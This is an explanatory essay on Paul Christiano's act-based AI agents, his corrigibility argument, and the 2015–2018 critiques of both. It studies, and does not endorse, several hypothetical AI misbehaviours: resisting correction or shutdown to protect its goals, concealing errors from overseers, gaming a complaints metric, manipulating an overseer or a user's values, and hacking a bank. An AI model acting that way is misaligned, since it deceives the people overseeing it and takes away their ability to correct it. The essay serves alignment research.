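# What "short-term instrumental preferences" meant in act-based AI agents, and the 2018–2019 dispute over it

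## Act-based agents and the three designs behind them, 2014–2015

An act-based agent is an AI system that chooses each action according to what its user would want it to do at that moment, and has no long-term goal of its own. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, developed the idea in a series of essays in the mid-2010s. He used the name for three rather different designs because he thought they all served their users' "short-term instrumental preferences". In 2018 and 2019 several readers returned to that phrase, especially the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argued that nobody had ever defined it precisely.

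Christiano published *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014 and a follow-up, on where to find a smart enough human judge, on 21 December. His essays on imitation and on narrow value learning followed in 2015. In a later essay that grouped the designs, he credited the word "act-based" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said he would use it until he heard something better. This writing appeared on Medium in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reposted the December 2014 essays in November 2018, so the critics were often responding to four-year-old text.

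A preference is instrumental when someone wants a thing as a means to something else. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit her sister has an instrumental preference for the ticket. If her sister turns up at her door, she has no use for the ticket except to get a refund. Her preference for seeing her sister may be terminal, meaning that she wants it for its own sake, or it may also be instrumental, serving another goal such as not being lonely. People tend to be much clearer about instrumental preferences like the one for the ticket than about their terminal preferences.

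Christiano's examples in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* vary a lot in scale. Some are small, such as getting an appointment onto Tuesday's calendar or fixing a bug without adding new ones. Others are much larger, such as acquiring resources and influence, understanding the world better, and staying in effective control of the AI systems one deploys. These larger goals are also means to other ends, but they take much longer to pursue.

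### The goal-directed agent

Christiano offered an alternative to the goal-directed agent, the kind of AI most safety researchers had in mind. A goal-directed agent has a utility function, U, that scores every way the long-run future might turn out. For each available action, the agent predicts the possible futures and their probabilities, then averages the scores of those futures, weighted by probability. It takes the action with the highest average.

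Everything then depends on U. Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate the problem using the example of an AI tasked with finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies. It might also build many robotic laboratories that run fast, efficient experiments but do great harm to the biosphere. A person could add "without doing anything drastic" and be understood, but naive attempts to formalize that condition usually turn out to be flawed when examined.

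A small error in U is also hard to repair. An agent that pursues X will generally act to keep pursuing X, because a version of itself with a different goal would bring about less X. Christiano concluded that a system with slightly wrong goals might never correct the mistake, and would have a motive to conceal it from the people who could.

Suppose a user, Maya, asks an assistant to arrange a meeting with three colleagues for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. If the assistant is goal-directed and U scores the success of Maya's project over five years, it may well book 2 p.m., but it may also calculate that the project would do better without one of the colleagues and leave him off the invitation. If the designers instead defined U as meetings held minus complaints received, the assistant would score as well by intercepting complaints as by avoiding the inconvenience that causes them.

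The formulas below compare the goal-directed rule with the three act-based ones. They condense what Christiano mostly put in words. In them, *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, E is an expected value, and argmax gives the action that maximizes the quantity after it.

| Agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed | a = argmax E[ U(long-run outcome) given s, a ] |
| Imitation | draw a from p, where p minimises D( p(a given s), p_human(a given s) ) |
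| Approval-directed | a = argmax E[ overseer's rating of a in s ] |
| Narrow value learner | infer the local objective r from the user's behaviour; then a = argmax E[ r(result) given s, a ] |

### Imitation

An imitator learns from records of a person doing the job. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, so that her outputs have the same format as the AI's. The learner then uses its own sensor readings to predict what she would do. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that some familiar systems already imitate people, with object recognition systems copying human labellers and translation systems copying human translators.

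Training reduces D, some measure of the difference between the AI's distribution over actions and the human's, without considering the consequences of those actions. If Maya would respond to this request by sending a 2 p.m. invitation seven times in ten and calling around first the other three, a perfect imitator would do each equally often. It would also double-book people as often as she does. Because this limits the AI to Maya's level of skill, Christiano proposed having it imitate a human who already has help from another AI.

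He thought a more serious problem was that a machine usually cannot copy a person exactly, and then it is unclear what the best copy is. Suppose a person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise topples the pile. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can topple them just as the person does. A robot that always topples the pile matches the person in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, also ranks the robot that always fails as the better copy. The divergence from the robot's distribution to the person's is ln 20, or about 3.0, for constant failure, and infinite for any robot that sometimes stacks slowly, since the person never does that.

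So the best mimic fails every time. The attractive guarantee that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do" is unavailable, and Christiano added that nobody should want it anyway, because it would rule out slow success, which the person never achieves. Maya's assistant could have the same problem. If she settles clashes by walking over to a colleague's desk, software can't do the same, and the closest it can come to her record may be to copy the days when she forgot to book the meeting.

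*Mimicry and meeting halfway* offers a partial fix, in which the human acts in ways that are easier to copy. Christiano sets this up as a game with a human called Hugh, a learner called Arthur and an evaluator called Eva, who guesses which of them produced each output. Arthur scores higher when Eva mistakes him for Hugh, while Hugh must complete the task and, as far as that allows, tries to pass for Arthur. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would presumably learn to stack slowly.

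The drawback is that Arthur learns only what the two can do in the same way. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their "intersection" cannot move at all, and it may be much weaker than either of them.

### Approval-direction

An approval-directed agent works from the ratings of an overseer, again Hugh, who scores some actions between 0 and 1. The AI learns to predict the scores he would give to others. Most of the ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to spend all his time scoring actions. In the simplest version, the AI estimates the score Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to evaluate it. Christiano preferred a few hours to a very long time because very long reflection might change what Hugh cares about.

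The AI takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate actions by the consequences he expects, so his long-run hopes can affect the result through his judgement of the action, but the AI does not separately plan towards them. Maya's assistant might predict a rating of 0.9 for a 2 p.m. invitation, 0.4 for a 10 a.m. invitation that would make a colleague miss his dental appointment, and 0.05 for inventing a client deadline to make everyone comply. It would then send the 2 p.m. invitation.

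The scale Hugh uses to rate actions can change what Arthur does. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is really best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives. For Arthur to stay put, Hugh must penalize unnecessary caution only slightly. If staying put gets, say, 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, while a safe crossing gets 1 and a fatal one gets 0, Arthur stays.

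The rule still contains an argmax, so the agent is still maximising something. IssaRice's page of wiki notes, *Possibility of act-based agents*, records the obvious doubt that such an agent might trick the overseer into approving. A 2026 essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, gives the clearest answer, taken from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the rating it will eventually receive has a reason to brainwash the human into giving a high one. But if the human's current judgement determines the plan's score, a plan to brainwash him scores badly and the agent drops it.

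In principle, that prevents manipulation, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes. Hugh may rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find that action. Christiano suggested making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, including the choice of which calculation to run next. He wrote that the most important question to follow up was probably whether anyone could build such a system without goal-directed reasoning somewhere inside it.

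The weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits performance, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. A chess program of this kind makes the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano listed ways to improve Hugh's evaluations, such as giving him more time, computers and assistants, or having him rate smaller steps, so that he judges how the program explores the game tree as well as its final move.

The 2026 essay questions whether this goes far enough. Useful work would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, so a learned stand-in has to replace the human, and it may judge plans differently from that person. A present-day supervisor also wouldn't know how to evaluate a plan involving futuristic nanotechnology.

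Christiano thought that which method was better depended on the system's abilities. Approval suits weak reasoners that are unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits reasoners strong enough to reproduce human behaviour. A system that can manipulate people but cannot imitate them is harder to handle, and he expected practical systems to have very uneven abilities of this kind.

### Narrow value learning

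A narrow value learner, in Christiano's sense, infers from the user's behaviour what she is currently trying to achieve. (Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later used the term more widely.) One family of methods for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for an objective that would explain the behaviour. The AI then plans for that objective as well as it can.

This lets the assistant use methods other than Maya's. From her request and her past scheduling, it infers that she wants a meeting on Tuesday with as little trouble as possible for the others. It reads four calendars and finds that swapping two room bookings and starting another meeting 15 minutes late would free everyone at 2 p.m. Maya would never have thought of that, but she can see at once that it is what she wanted. The assistant doesn't ask whether the meeting is worth holding. A narrow learner may correct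 errors that the user would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals for the sake of the user's long-term values.

Christiano contrasted this with ambitious value learning, which aims at what a person ultimately wants. An ambitious learner could keep pursuing its user's goals even if she died tomorrow. To do that, it would need to know her preferences on matters where people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and to extend those preferences to technologies nobody has foreseen.

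The narrow version can only be as good as the objective it infers. An assistant that has learned "inconvenience" purely from calendar clashes will schedule the meeting during the half-hour when a colleague picks up his children. Christiano also conceded that clever machines will eventually make much better long-term plans than people, and that it wasn't clear whether anything short of the ambitious approach would let people use those plans. His main reply was that the narrow approach could cover large instrumental goals too. If an AI could learn a robust notion of "meaningful control", it could gather resources for its user and leave them under her control without working out what she ultimately values.

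In the table, though, the rule for narrow value learning has the same form as the goal-directed one. The two differ only in what r covers compared with U, and an r that includes "acquire influence in the world" already spans decades. One can state the rules for imitation and approval-direction without the words "short-term" or "instrumental", but narrow value learning differs from the goal-directed design almost only because of those words.

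### Amplification and distillation

All three designs make the AI depend on human abilities in some way, so Christiano proposed increasing the human's abilities along with the AI's. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. This team is slower than the AI alone but more capable. In the distillation step, a new AI learns to do quickly what the team does slowly, and the team uses copies of it in the next round. Any of the three designs could work for distillation. The new AI could copy the team's decisions, take the actions the team would rate highest, or infer what the team is trying to do and plan for that. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented the scheme as a way to specify goals "beyond human scale" by showing how to decompose a task, without labelled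 data or a reward function. Experiments up to then had covered only toy algorithmic problems.

Christiano hoped to preserve corrigibility from round to round. A corrigible AI accepts correction from the people responsible for it and helps them make it, including when they want to shut the AI down or modify it. Christiano used the word more broadly than its original sense. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* compares what he meant to a bundle of honesty, loyalty, obedience, forthrightness and integrity.

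## What the restriction was meant to exclude, 2015–2017

Christiano didn't define "short-term instrumental preferences" in these essays. He used the phrase in *Act based agents*, the essay that grouped the three designs, and went straight on to why such agents might be safe. The essay appeared on Arbital, a wiki where AI safety researchers posted explanations and argued in the comments. Readers have to use the contrasts he drew between his own kind of AI and others to work out what the phrase excluded. There are four, and they don't all exclude the same things.

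### What an act-based agent leaves to its user

The restriction most clearly excluded ultimate values. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes an ambitious extreme in which, if humanity disappeared tomorrow, the AI could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. To do that, the AI would need a position on population ethics (roughly, how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and on which creatures matter. Christiano thought it was unclear how to solve this even with unlimited computing power, and he doubted that people have a single unified "what I want" in many of these cases. An AI that only helps people with what they are doing now can leave such questions to them.

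An ambitious learner might also adopt "radically different subgoals" from its user's for months or years if it thought they would better achieve what the user really wanted. Suppose Maya's assistant works out that she cares most about her family and a quiet life, and that her job gives her neither. An ambitious assistant might start turning down projects on her behalf, and it might be right about what she wants. A narrow assistant would keep arranging the meetings she is trying to arrange. At most, it would point out that one of them falls on her daughter's birthday, which she would recognise as a mistake.

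Christiano also ruled out an AI acting with more foresight than its user. He called this a drawback of all three designs, because the AI can only behave wisely if the user is wise. Users would roughly need to be "intellectual peers" of their AI systems. He thought this might be realistic, because users can draw on any technology they have, including other act-based agents, and can delegate the job to people they trust, as they already do with Google's engineers. He also thought it would be fine for a person to take a few days over a decision that the AI makes in a few seconds. At that pace, she could evaluate only a tiny share of the AI's decisions, and the AI would have to predict her verdict on the rest.

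The last exclusion covers plans the user can't follow. If people can't understand how an action helps them achieve their goals, Christiano wrote in the Arbital essay, "then that action doesn't get taken." This differs slightly from the limit on foresight. Maya would never have thought of the room swap, but it still passes because she understands it once she sees it. A plan that rests on a ten-thousand-page proof would fail, even if it were correct and only arranged tomorrow's meeting. "Short-term" is an odd name for this restriction, which has nothing to do with how long anything takes.

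Christiano wanted this way of supervising AI to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then. He thought all contemporary thinking about AI would be obsolete by that time, and he saw no strong case for planning much further ahead.

### Why a poor model of the user might be enough

Limited foresight was a cost, but Christiano thought it was also part of the reason these agents would be robust to certain errors. His argument goes roughly like this:

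1. An AI with only the vaguest understanding of people can guess that its user doesn't want to die. This covers all three designs: she wouldn't approve of the AI killing her, she wouldn't do it herself, and it wouldn't serve her instrumental preferences.
2. The AI can guess just as easily that she doesn't want it to manipulate her.
3. So an AI that is wrong about her in many other ways will still tend to ask her what to do, without manipulating her answer.
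4. Her answers correct its mistakes, and in the long run it ends up in the same place as an AI that started with a better model.

Christiano pictured a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours around the right interpretation of human preferences. Designers only have to land somewhere in the crater. A goal-directed agent leaves no such margin for error, because an agent with a slightly wrong utility function will act to keep that function.

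If Maya's assistant wrongly believes that she likes early meetings, it books one for 8 a.m., she complains, and it stops booking them. An assistant maximising the success of her project over five years could have an equally small error in its goal and treat her complaint as an obstacle to that goal.

Much depends on the fourth step. Asking helps only if the AI then does what the user says and nothing irreversible happens before it asks.

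### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was too optimistic, and Christiano recorded his complaint in the comments on Arbital. A system that learns to predict people will look for general rules. It might settle on the rule that people take and approve of whatever maximises expected utility, using a notion of utility fitted to its data. But the values, priors and decision theory it has learned won't exactly match those of real people. The difference may not show in everyday cases, but in some unusual case the rule may favour an action that kills the users, and the system will predict that they approve.

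Suppose a stranger emails Maya that 10³⁰ people in another universe will die unless she gives him control of her company's servers. A predictor that models her as maximising expected lives saved might give his story a probability of 10⁻²⁰. It then calculates that complying saves 10¹⁰ lives on average and predicts that she will comply, but the real Maya deletes the email. Philosophers call this sort of case Pascal's mugging.

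The prediction that people would endorse their own deaths looks absurd to a human. Christiano didn't think it would be very hard for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain, because people talk about their decisions. A system that understands how people's words relate to their actions can infer from "that would be a catastrophic mistake" that the speaker won't do it. The system also doesn't have to get a strange case right the first time, as long as it can tell that it is unsure. Christiano also thought that a simple utility-maximising model of people would already do badly on ordinary decisions.

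The two men had a related argument about "genies". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* takes this word from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to an AI that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort. A "sovereign", by contrast, pursues long-term goals on its own. Christiano proposed turning a genie into an act-based agent by having it predict most of its user's responses instead of asking for them. He claimed that if the user behaved sensibly, this version would fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have too, or if it made a prediction that seemed "obviously and badly wrong".

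In a comment dated 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out that what is obvious to a person may not be obvious from the data. In his example, a human can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" for each. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The human thinks this is an idiotic mistake, but it was a reasonable prediction from what the AI had seen. The barrels stand for matters of value or philosophy where the answers to nine cases don't settle the tenth.

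Yudkowsky also worried about small errors adding up. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of making a vital objection in each round of instructions. The best guess for any single round is that she won't make it, so if the AI always acts on the best guess, the objection never comes up. A real user would make it at least once in a hundred rounds with a probability of about 63%, if the rounds are independent. An AI that sampled its predictions in proportion to their probability would predict the objection about as often as she would make it. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that leaving it out of all hundred rounds was itself a large prediction error. He still thought that a system with patchy knowledge of people might make that kind of error, and that things might decline gradually over a million simulated rounds.

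The barrels seem a more serious problem for Christiano than the example of killing the user. It's hard to believe that a model trained on a great deal of human speech would miss that people object to dying. His fallback was that the AI only has to notice when it is unsure, but all ten barrels look the same to the AI, so it would have no reason to be unsure about the tenth.

Christiano regarded much of this as an empirical question. On another Arbital page, he wrote that an act-based agent would treat the order "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. Getting cars painted would count in a step's favour, but the user would reject a plan with huge side effects, and the AI should learn to avoid such plans. He wanted to turn nearly all the problems of a safe genie into learning problems of this kind and then find out which were hard. Yudkowsky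 expected some of them to be hard to learn and worried about finding out too late. A toy model might seem to learn a concept perfectly because its test problems were just like its training problems, but that would not be evidence of whether a superhuman system could make the harder generalisation it would need to make. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

Another commenter on the Arbital essay, Ryan Carey, thought the crater argument might hold if the AI drew its actions from roughly the range of things humans do. But an AI that optimises will still run into extreme cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose that out of a million possible actions, one is disastrous but, by mistake, has the highest predicted rating. An AI that picks at random chooses it one time in a million, while an AI that searches for the highest rating chooses it every time. Carey also mentioned quantilizing,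 a compromise in which the AI picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of human-like actions. Picking from the top 1%, it would choose the disastrous action one time in ten thousand.

Christiano made the robustness argument for imitation, approval-direction and narrow value learning together, but it looks stronger for imitation, because the other two search for a maximum.

### Three defences of the narrow approach

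A safe agent might still be too limited to matter, but Christiano gave three reasons to think a narrow learner could be much more capable than it first appears.

The broadest reason concerns large instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in effective control of one's AI systems. An AI that pursued these "using all of its ingenuity" need not be at much of a disadvantage against AIs with goals of their own. It would have to learn what "meaningful control" is, but it wouldn't have to settle questions where people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking the user and collecting data as circumstances changed.

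Acquiring resources could take decades and thousands of decisions, and it is never finished, whereas Maya can look at her calendar to check whether her meeting will happen by Tuesday. By the definition in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, acquiring resources isn't an order a genie takes, because more effort always achieves more of it.

It also undoes most of the exclusions. An AI that uses all its ingenuity to gather resources will have more foresight than its user, and it may well do things she can't understand. To make Maya rich, it might spend two years pursuing mining rights in a country she has never heard of, a subgoal she would never have had on her own. The only remaining restriction is that the AI doesn't decide what the resources are ultimately for.

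Christiano could reply that Maya approves each action as it comes, but how much that helps depends on what counts as an action. IssaRice noticed that Christiano sometimes treated something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single action. If an action can be that large, choosing one action at a time doesn't limit the AI very much.

Christiano's next reason was that an AI doesn't need to know what people ultimately value to help them think. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to close an office, and her spreadsheet counts the rent twice. Her short-term objective is to add up the costs correctly, so the AI can fix the error without any view on how much the jobs in that office matter compared with the savings. Christiano suggested combining this kind of correction with more time, a large community of advisers and automated tools.

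He then suggested that the results could define value, so that an outcome is valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. A narrow learner would then have to deal with the same questions as an ambitious one. The AI would still infer only how Maya wants to reason, but the conclusions of that reasoning, whether real or hypothetical, could guide what it does about the distant future. By 2019 the distinction between what people want now and what they would want on reflection had become a large part of the dispute.

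The third reason was bootstrapping. People working with AI assistants may be able to make and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves. If so, each assistant may only need to help with the task at hand. *Approval directed agents* gives examples of how this could work for supervision. Arthur, the AI, might advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him in real time while he rates actions, or serve as the overseer of a more powerful successor.

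Of the three, bootstrapping fits the four exclusions best. The long-term plan belongs to the people, and no single assistant needs more foresight than the people and assistants who supervise it. But if Maya's plan for next year depends on the advice of fifty assistants, it's hard to say how much of the foresight is hers. Unless she understands their advice well enough to judge it, the limit on foresight has no practical effect.

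### The chess ladder

Christiano knew he hadn't explained where narrow preferences stop. In the Arbital essay, he imagined a machine choosing a chess move and listed the preferences he might have about it, from the move itself to the rest of his life. He added that one could go narrower still, to preferences about each step of the thinking that produces the move. In the table below, the first example and the last column are illustrations, and the other examples are his.

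| What the preference is about | Example | What an AI serving only this preference could do |
|---|---|---|
| A step of thought | Look at castling next | Examine one line of play |
| The move | Castling looks best | Castle |
| The move's consequences | Don't lose the bishop | Make any move that saves the bishop |
| The outcome of the game | Win | Play any series of moves that wins |
| What follows from winning | People respect the research team | Win, or publicise the team in some other way |
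| Distant consequences | Live a fulfilling life | Give up chess altogether |

Further down the table, the AI has more ways to satisfy the preference, it takes longer to find out whether it succeeded, and people are less sure what success would be. These don't all change at the same rate. Winning takes much longer than castling, but everyone agrees on what a win is, while "respect" might be apparent the next morning and still be very hard to measure.

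The word "instrumental" excludes little. Castling is a means to winning, and winning is a means to respect. A fulfilling life is probably the only thing a person wants for its own sake, so "instrumental" excludes that preference and leaves all the others. Any further exclusion has to come from "short-term", and Christiano didn't say how short that was.

He wrote that there was clearly a difference between act-based agents and traditional rational agents, but that it was "not entirely clear what the key difference is". He didn't know exactly what "narrow" preferences meant, at what scales outcomes would be robust to errors, or at what scales an AI could learn the preferences. The last two scales might well differ. An AI could learn very accurately what it takes to win at chess and still do harm if it pursued the win by any means available, such as distracting the opponent.

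The author's case for safety therefore rested on a property he couldn't yet locate. He thought this was a reason to study act-based agents further. At the time, he thought the most promising direction for work on AI control was to address the problems these agents shared, especially keeping humans up to speed with their AI.

### Corrigibility as something users want

Two years later, Christiano generalized the robustness argument. *Corrigibility*, published on 10 June 2017, describes an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed, and clarify their preferences. It also helps them acquire resources and keep effective control of those resources, so corrigibility now included the large instrumental goals from the earlier essay.

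He claimed that a benign act-based agent would be corrigible if its users wanted it to be. By "benign" he meant that the agent optimises in accordance with its users' preferences. He argued that people have short-term preferences about the AI itself, including that it should turn off when they press the off button. An act-based agent serves those preferences, so it turns off. If users are on average unhappy with how corrigible it is, then "by construction" it has made a mistake about what they prefer.

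The usual view was that advanced AI would protect its utility function from modification. Stephen Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all systems would do this, and other researchers had looked for special changes that would remove the incentive. Christiano thought act-based agents were generally an exception, because the overseer has preferences about whether the agent protects its utility function. Such an agent would not need carefully balanced incentives to make it accept an off button.

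He contrasted this with an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals that it shares with its overseer. Suppose such an AI has almost exactly Maya's values, but cares slightly more than she does about the growth of her company. It usually lets her correct it because her corrections tend to help. But if she tries to switch it off to stop an expansion that it values more than she does, it has a reason to prevent her, so a slight difference in values makes them adversaries. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to serve a human's goals while learning what they are. Christiano thought the same conflict could arise there if the AI inferred her values a little differently from how she would on reflection.

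An act-based agent can also be wrong about its overseer, so Christiano had to show that it would rarely be wrong about whether she would object to being manipulated. He considered an approval-directed agent weighing an action precisely because it would manipulate the overseer, and argued that her objection shouldn't be hard to predict. Yudkowsky had suggested that this prediction only seems easy to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is objectively fairly easy compared with devising a deceptive plan, so an AI capable of strategic deception ought to be able to do it. He also expected predictions to improve as AI systems became smarter, so if early systems predicted well enough to be corrigible, later ones should too.

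This is a better answer to the barrels than the one he gave in 2015, because when an AI picks a plan for its deceptiveness, the difference that matters is easy to see. The newer answer doesn't cover plans that the AI picks for other reasons and that happen to mislead the overseer, which Carey's point about optimisation suggests are likely. Christiano also set aside failures of the predictor itself in situations unlike its training. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, which means looking for inputs that make a system fail and training it on them. IssaRice lists a related doubt, that the best way to predict the overseer might involve creating goal-seeking processes inside the agent, which might eventually overpower the act-based part.

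The essay's other main claim is that corrigible agents become more corrigible over time. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences passes the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it only roughly understands what she wants, it can tell that she would want it to understand better. Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that AI systems that start out close enough to corrigible would tend to correct their errors as they design new AI systems.

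A toy calculation shows what this requires. Suppose an agent's picture of its overseer is off by 10 points, and building each new generation adds 3 points of error. If each agent simply copies its picture, the error goes to 13, then 16, then 19, and keeps growing. If each agent first gets the overseer to correct half of the existing error, it goes to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and approaches 6. But if an agent becomes so wrong that it stops asking for corrections or stops listening to them, the error starts growing by 3 points per generation again.

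This mattered for amplification because the values of the team, made up of a person and AI copies, might drift from round to round. Christiano argued that the team would keep trying to correct the drift unless it was large enough to destroy corrigibility. He wrote that he should have been arguing all along that amplification preserves corrigibility, rather than that it preserves being benign, since corrigibility only has to be good enough, not exact.

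He called the picture a simplification and "not at all formal". Some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly throw it out of the ravine, and designers would have to make those changes unlikely. Yudkowsky wanted a version of corrigibility simple enough to formalize and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while weak might reconsider the principle once smarter and behave in unforeseen ways. Christiano expected corrigibility to influence how the AI reasoned, rather than be a principle it considered explicitly. He thought there was maybe a 50–50 chance that people could state a clean concept in advance that would play an important part in analysing AI systems.

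The condition "if its users want it to be" also limits the claim. Suppose Maya gets tired of her assistant's questions and wants them to stop. An act-based agent that serves this preference stops asking, and its mistakes about her then go uncorrected unless she notices them herself.

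## Objections in 2018: drifting values, learnability and long-term planning

In 2018, critics focused on the claim in *Corrigibility* that users' preferences would keep an act-based agent corrigible. One worry was that the agent might change those preferences.

### Whose wants, and when

In *The limits of corrigibility*, published on 10 April, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagined an AI serving as valet to an ageing billionaire. The billionaire is writing his will and asks for the family photo albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting the best photos of one grandnephew on top, which would plainly be manipulation. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to judge by.

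Armstrong then gave two harder versions of the case. In one, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a badly mistaken picture of himself in his prime. The valet could try to keep the present man in control, the past man, or the past man as the present one imagines him. In the other, the billionaire wants to give to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress administrative costs, health or animals. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas and would shape what he values afterwards.

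Armstrong thought it was pointless for an AI to learn to avoid lies, threats and slanted information if it could still bring anyone to any conclusion through a pleasant hour's conversation. He concluded that corrigibility has to be judged by comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal. To make that comparison, the AI would largely have to work out what human values are, and it might as well then pursue them directly. If Armstrong was right, a narrow approach couldn't leave the question of human values to the user after all.

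Christiano agreed in the comments that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely, but he thought one could ask the AI what it was trying to do. If it admitted that a conversation was meant to make him value X, he would tell it that this was wrong, and it would stop. The AI could lie, but further questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. He hoped a series of such tests would separate corrigible AIs from deceptive ones, with no borderline cases.

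Armstrong answered that it's trivial to mislead people with the truth. If asked about its aim, the AI could say that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Rohin Shah thought the AI's motives could determine whether it was corrigible even in the charity case. He would call it incorrigible if it stressed administrative costs because they made charities easier for it to evaluate, but he would accept it doing so because the billionaire was frugal. Ideally, he thought, the AI would also tell the billionaire which arguments would convince him and ask which ones he would approve of it using.

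Wei Dai objected that even an honest AI could lead Christiano to the wrong values. Suppose an AI tells Christiano that he should probably value X and offers to go through the arguments for and against. Its understanding of moral philosophy gives too much weight to some kinds of argument, and it tries to present the arguments clearly, which happens to make them very convincing. Christiano could ask many questions, get honest answers to all of them, and still end up wrongly believing that he should value X.

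Dai thought this weakened the claim that corrigibility is a basin of attraction. If the AI is corrigible to the user as she originally was, nothing pulls it back after it has changed her mind. If it is corrigible to the user as she is now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing what she wants. Suppose Maya wants to keep her company small. Over several months, her assistant's honest but one-sided briefings persuade her that she owes it to her staff to expand. She now wants the assistant to look for companies to buy, and it fully satisfies that short-term preference by doing so.

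Christiano said the AI should be corrigible to the current user and influence her values only in the way she wants, "so that we aren't at a disadvantage relative to normal reflection." He wasn't hoping for an AI that eliminated moral error, since people also make moral errors when they deliberate alone, but he said it could at least be as careful as they would be about irreversible commitments.

Dai replied that he only wanted an AI to be as competent in philosophy as in science or persuasion. He argued that small mistakes about how a user wants her values to change could compound, and that she may have hardly any idea what changes she wants, in which case the AI's own tendencies would determine them. He also doubted that caution about values would work if everything else was advancing quickly. Christiano accepted that these were open problems that corrigibility didn't solve, but he gave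 them a much lower priority. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries had done more than AI would to shift people's values in ways they didn't endorse.

Christiano has a good answer to covert manipulation, but a much weaker one to honest persuasion. To know whether Maya is at a disadvantage relative to normal reflection, someone has to know where her own reflection would have led, and it could have led to several places. Armstrong thought the methods he was working on could at best turn manipulation into a random walk. If each of 100 conversations moves Maya's views by one unit in a random direction, she will typically end up about 10 units from where she began, compared with 100 units if they all push the same way. Dai's honest AI has the same bias every time, so its effects add up even though it isn't trying to push her anywhere.

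### What small pieces leave out

Dai (2018) had already raised a different problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, about how the AI would learn to be corrigible. Christiano wanted amplification to split tasks into small pieces for security, because a large or strange input might corrupt the judgement of the person reading it. He accepted that this would lose some human abilities and leave an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

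Dai compared this to translation. A translator knows a great deal that she can't put into words, and she can use it only when she sees a whole sentence in context, not fragments. He thought being helpful was similar. When he tried to be corrigible himself, he seemed to build a model of the user from everything he knew, use it to interpret the request, and then balance the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. He couldn't have written down how he did most of this.

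Suppose Maya writes, "Can you deal with Tom before Friday?" Someone who knows that Tom is an unpaid supplier and that Maya hates owing people money will understand that she wants to pay him, but a worker who sees only "deal with Tom" won't. Dai also worried that the worker might not notice the ambiguity, because people with a shallow understanding of a language often miss it.

Dai thought an amplified AI would face the same problem if it tried to learn what it lacks from books, recordings and other people. Learning from people in large pieces risks corrupting those people, and small pieces don't carry enough information. He didn't see a clear way for the AI to learn corrigibility safely.

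In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and undetectably hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He said the AI would be incorrigible only if, for example, it made the hack undetectable because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He wanted to begin with a small core of reasoning that didn't develop incorrigible optimisation as it was amplified. The core's ability to model the user and detect ambiguity could improve along the way.

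Christiano also explained how workers could divide a task without introducing such optimisation. If a worker asks which behaviour is best according to a list of Maya's values, whoever answers will treat the list as final and see no value in learning more about her. If the worker asks what to do given that the list is only a best guess, checking with her may be the best action. Even a worker who wants to know the fastest way to make toast should ask for the fastest *corrigible* way. He thought it looked possible to carry this condition through every step, but he wasn't sure.

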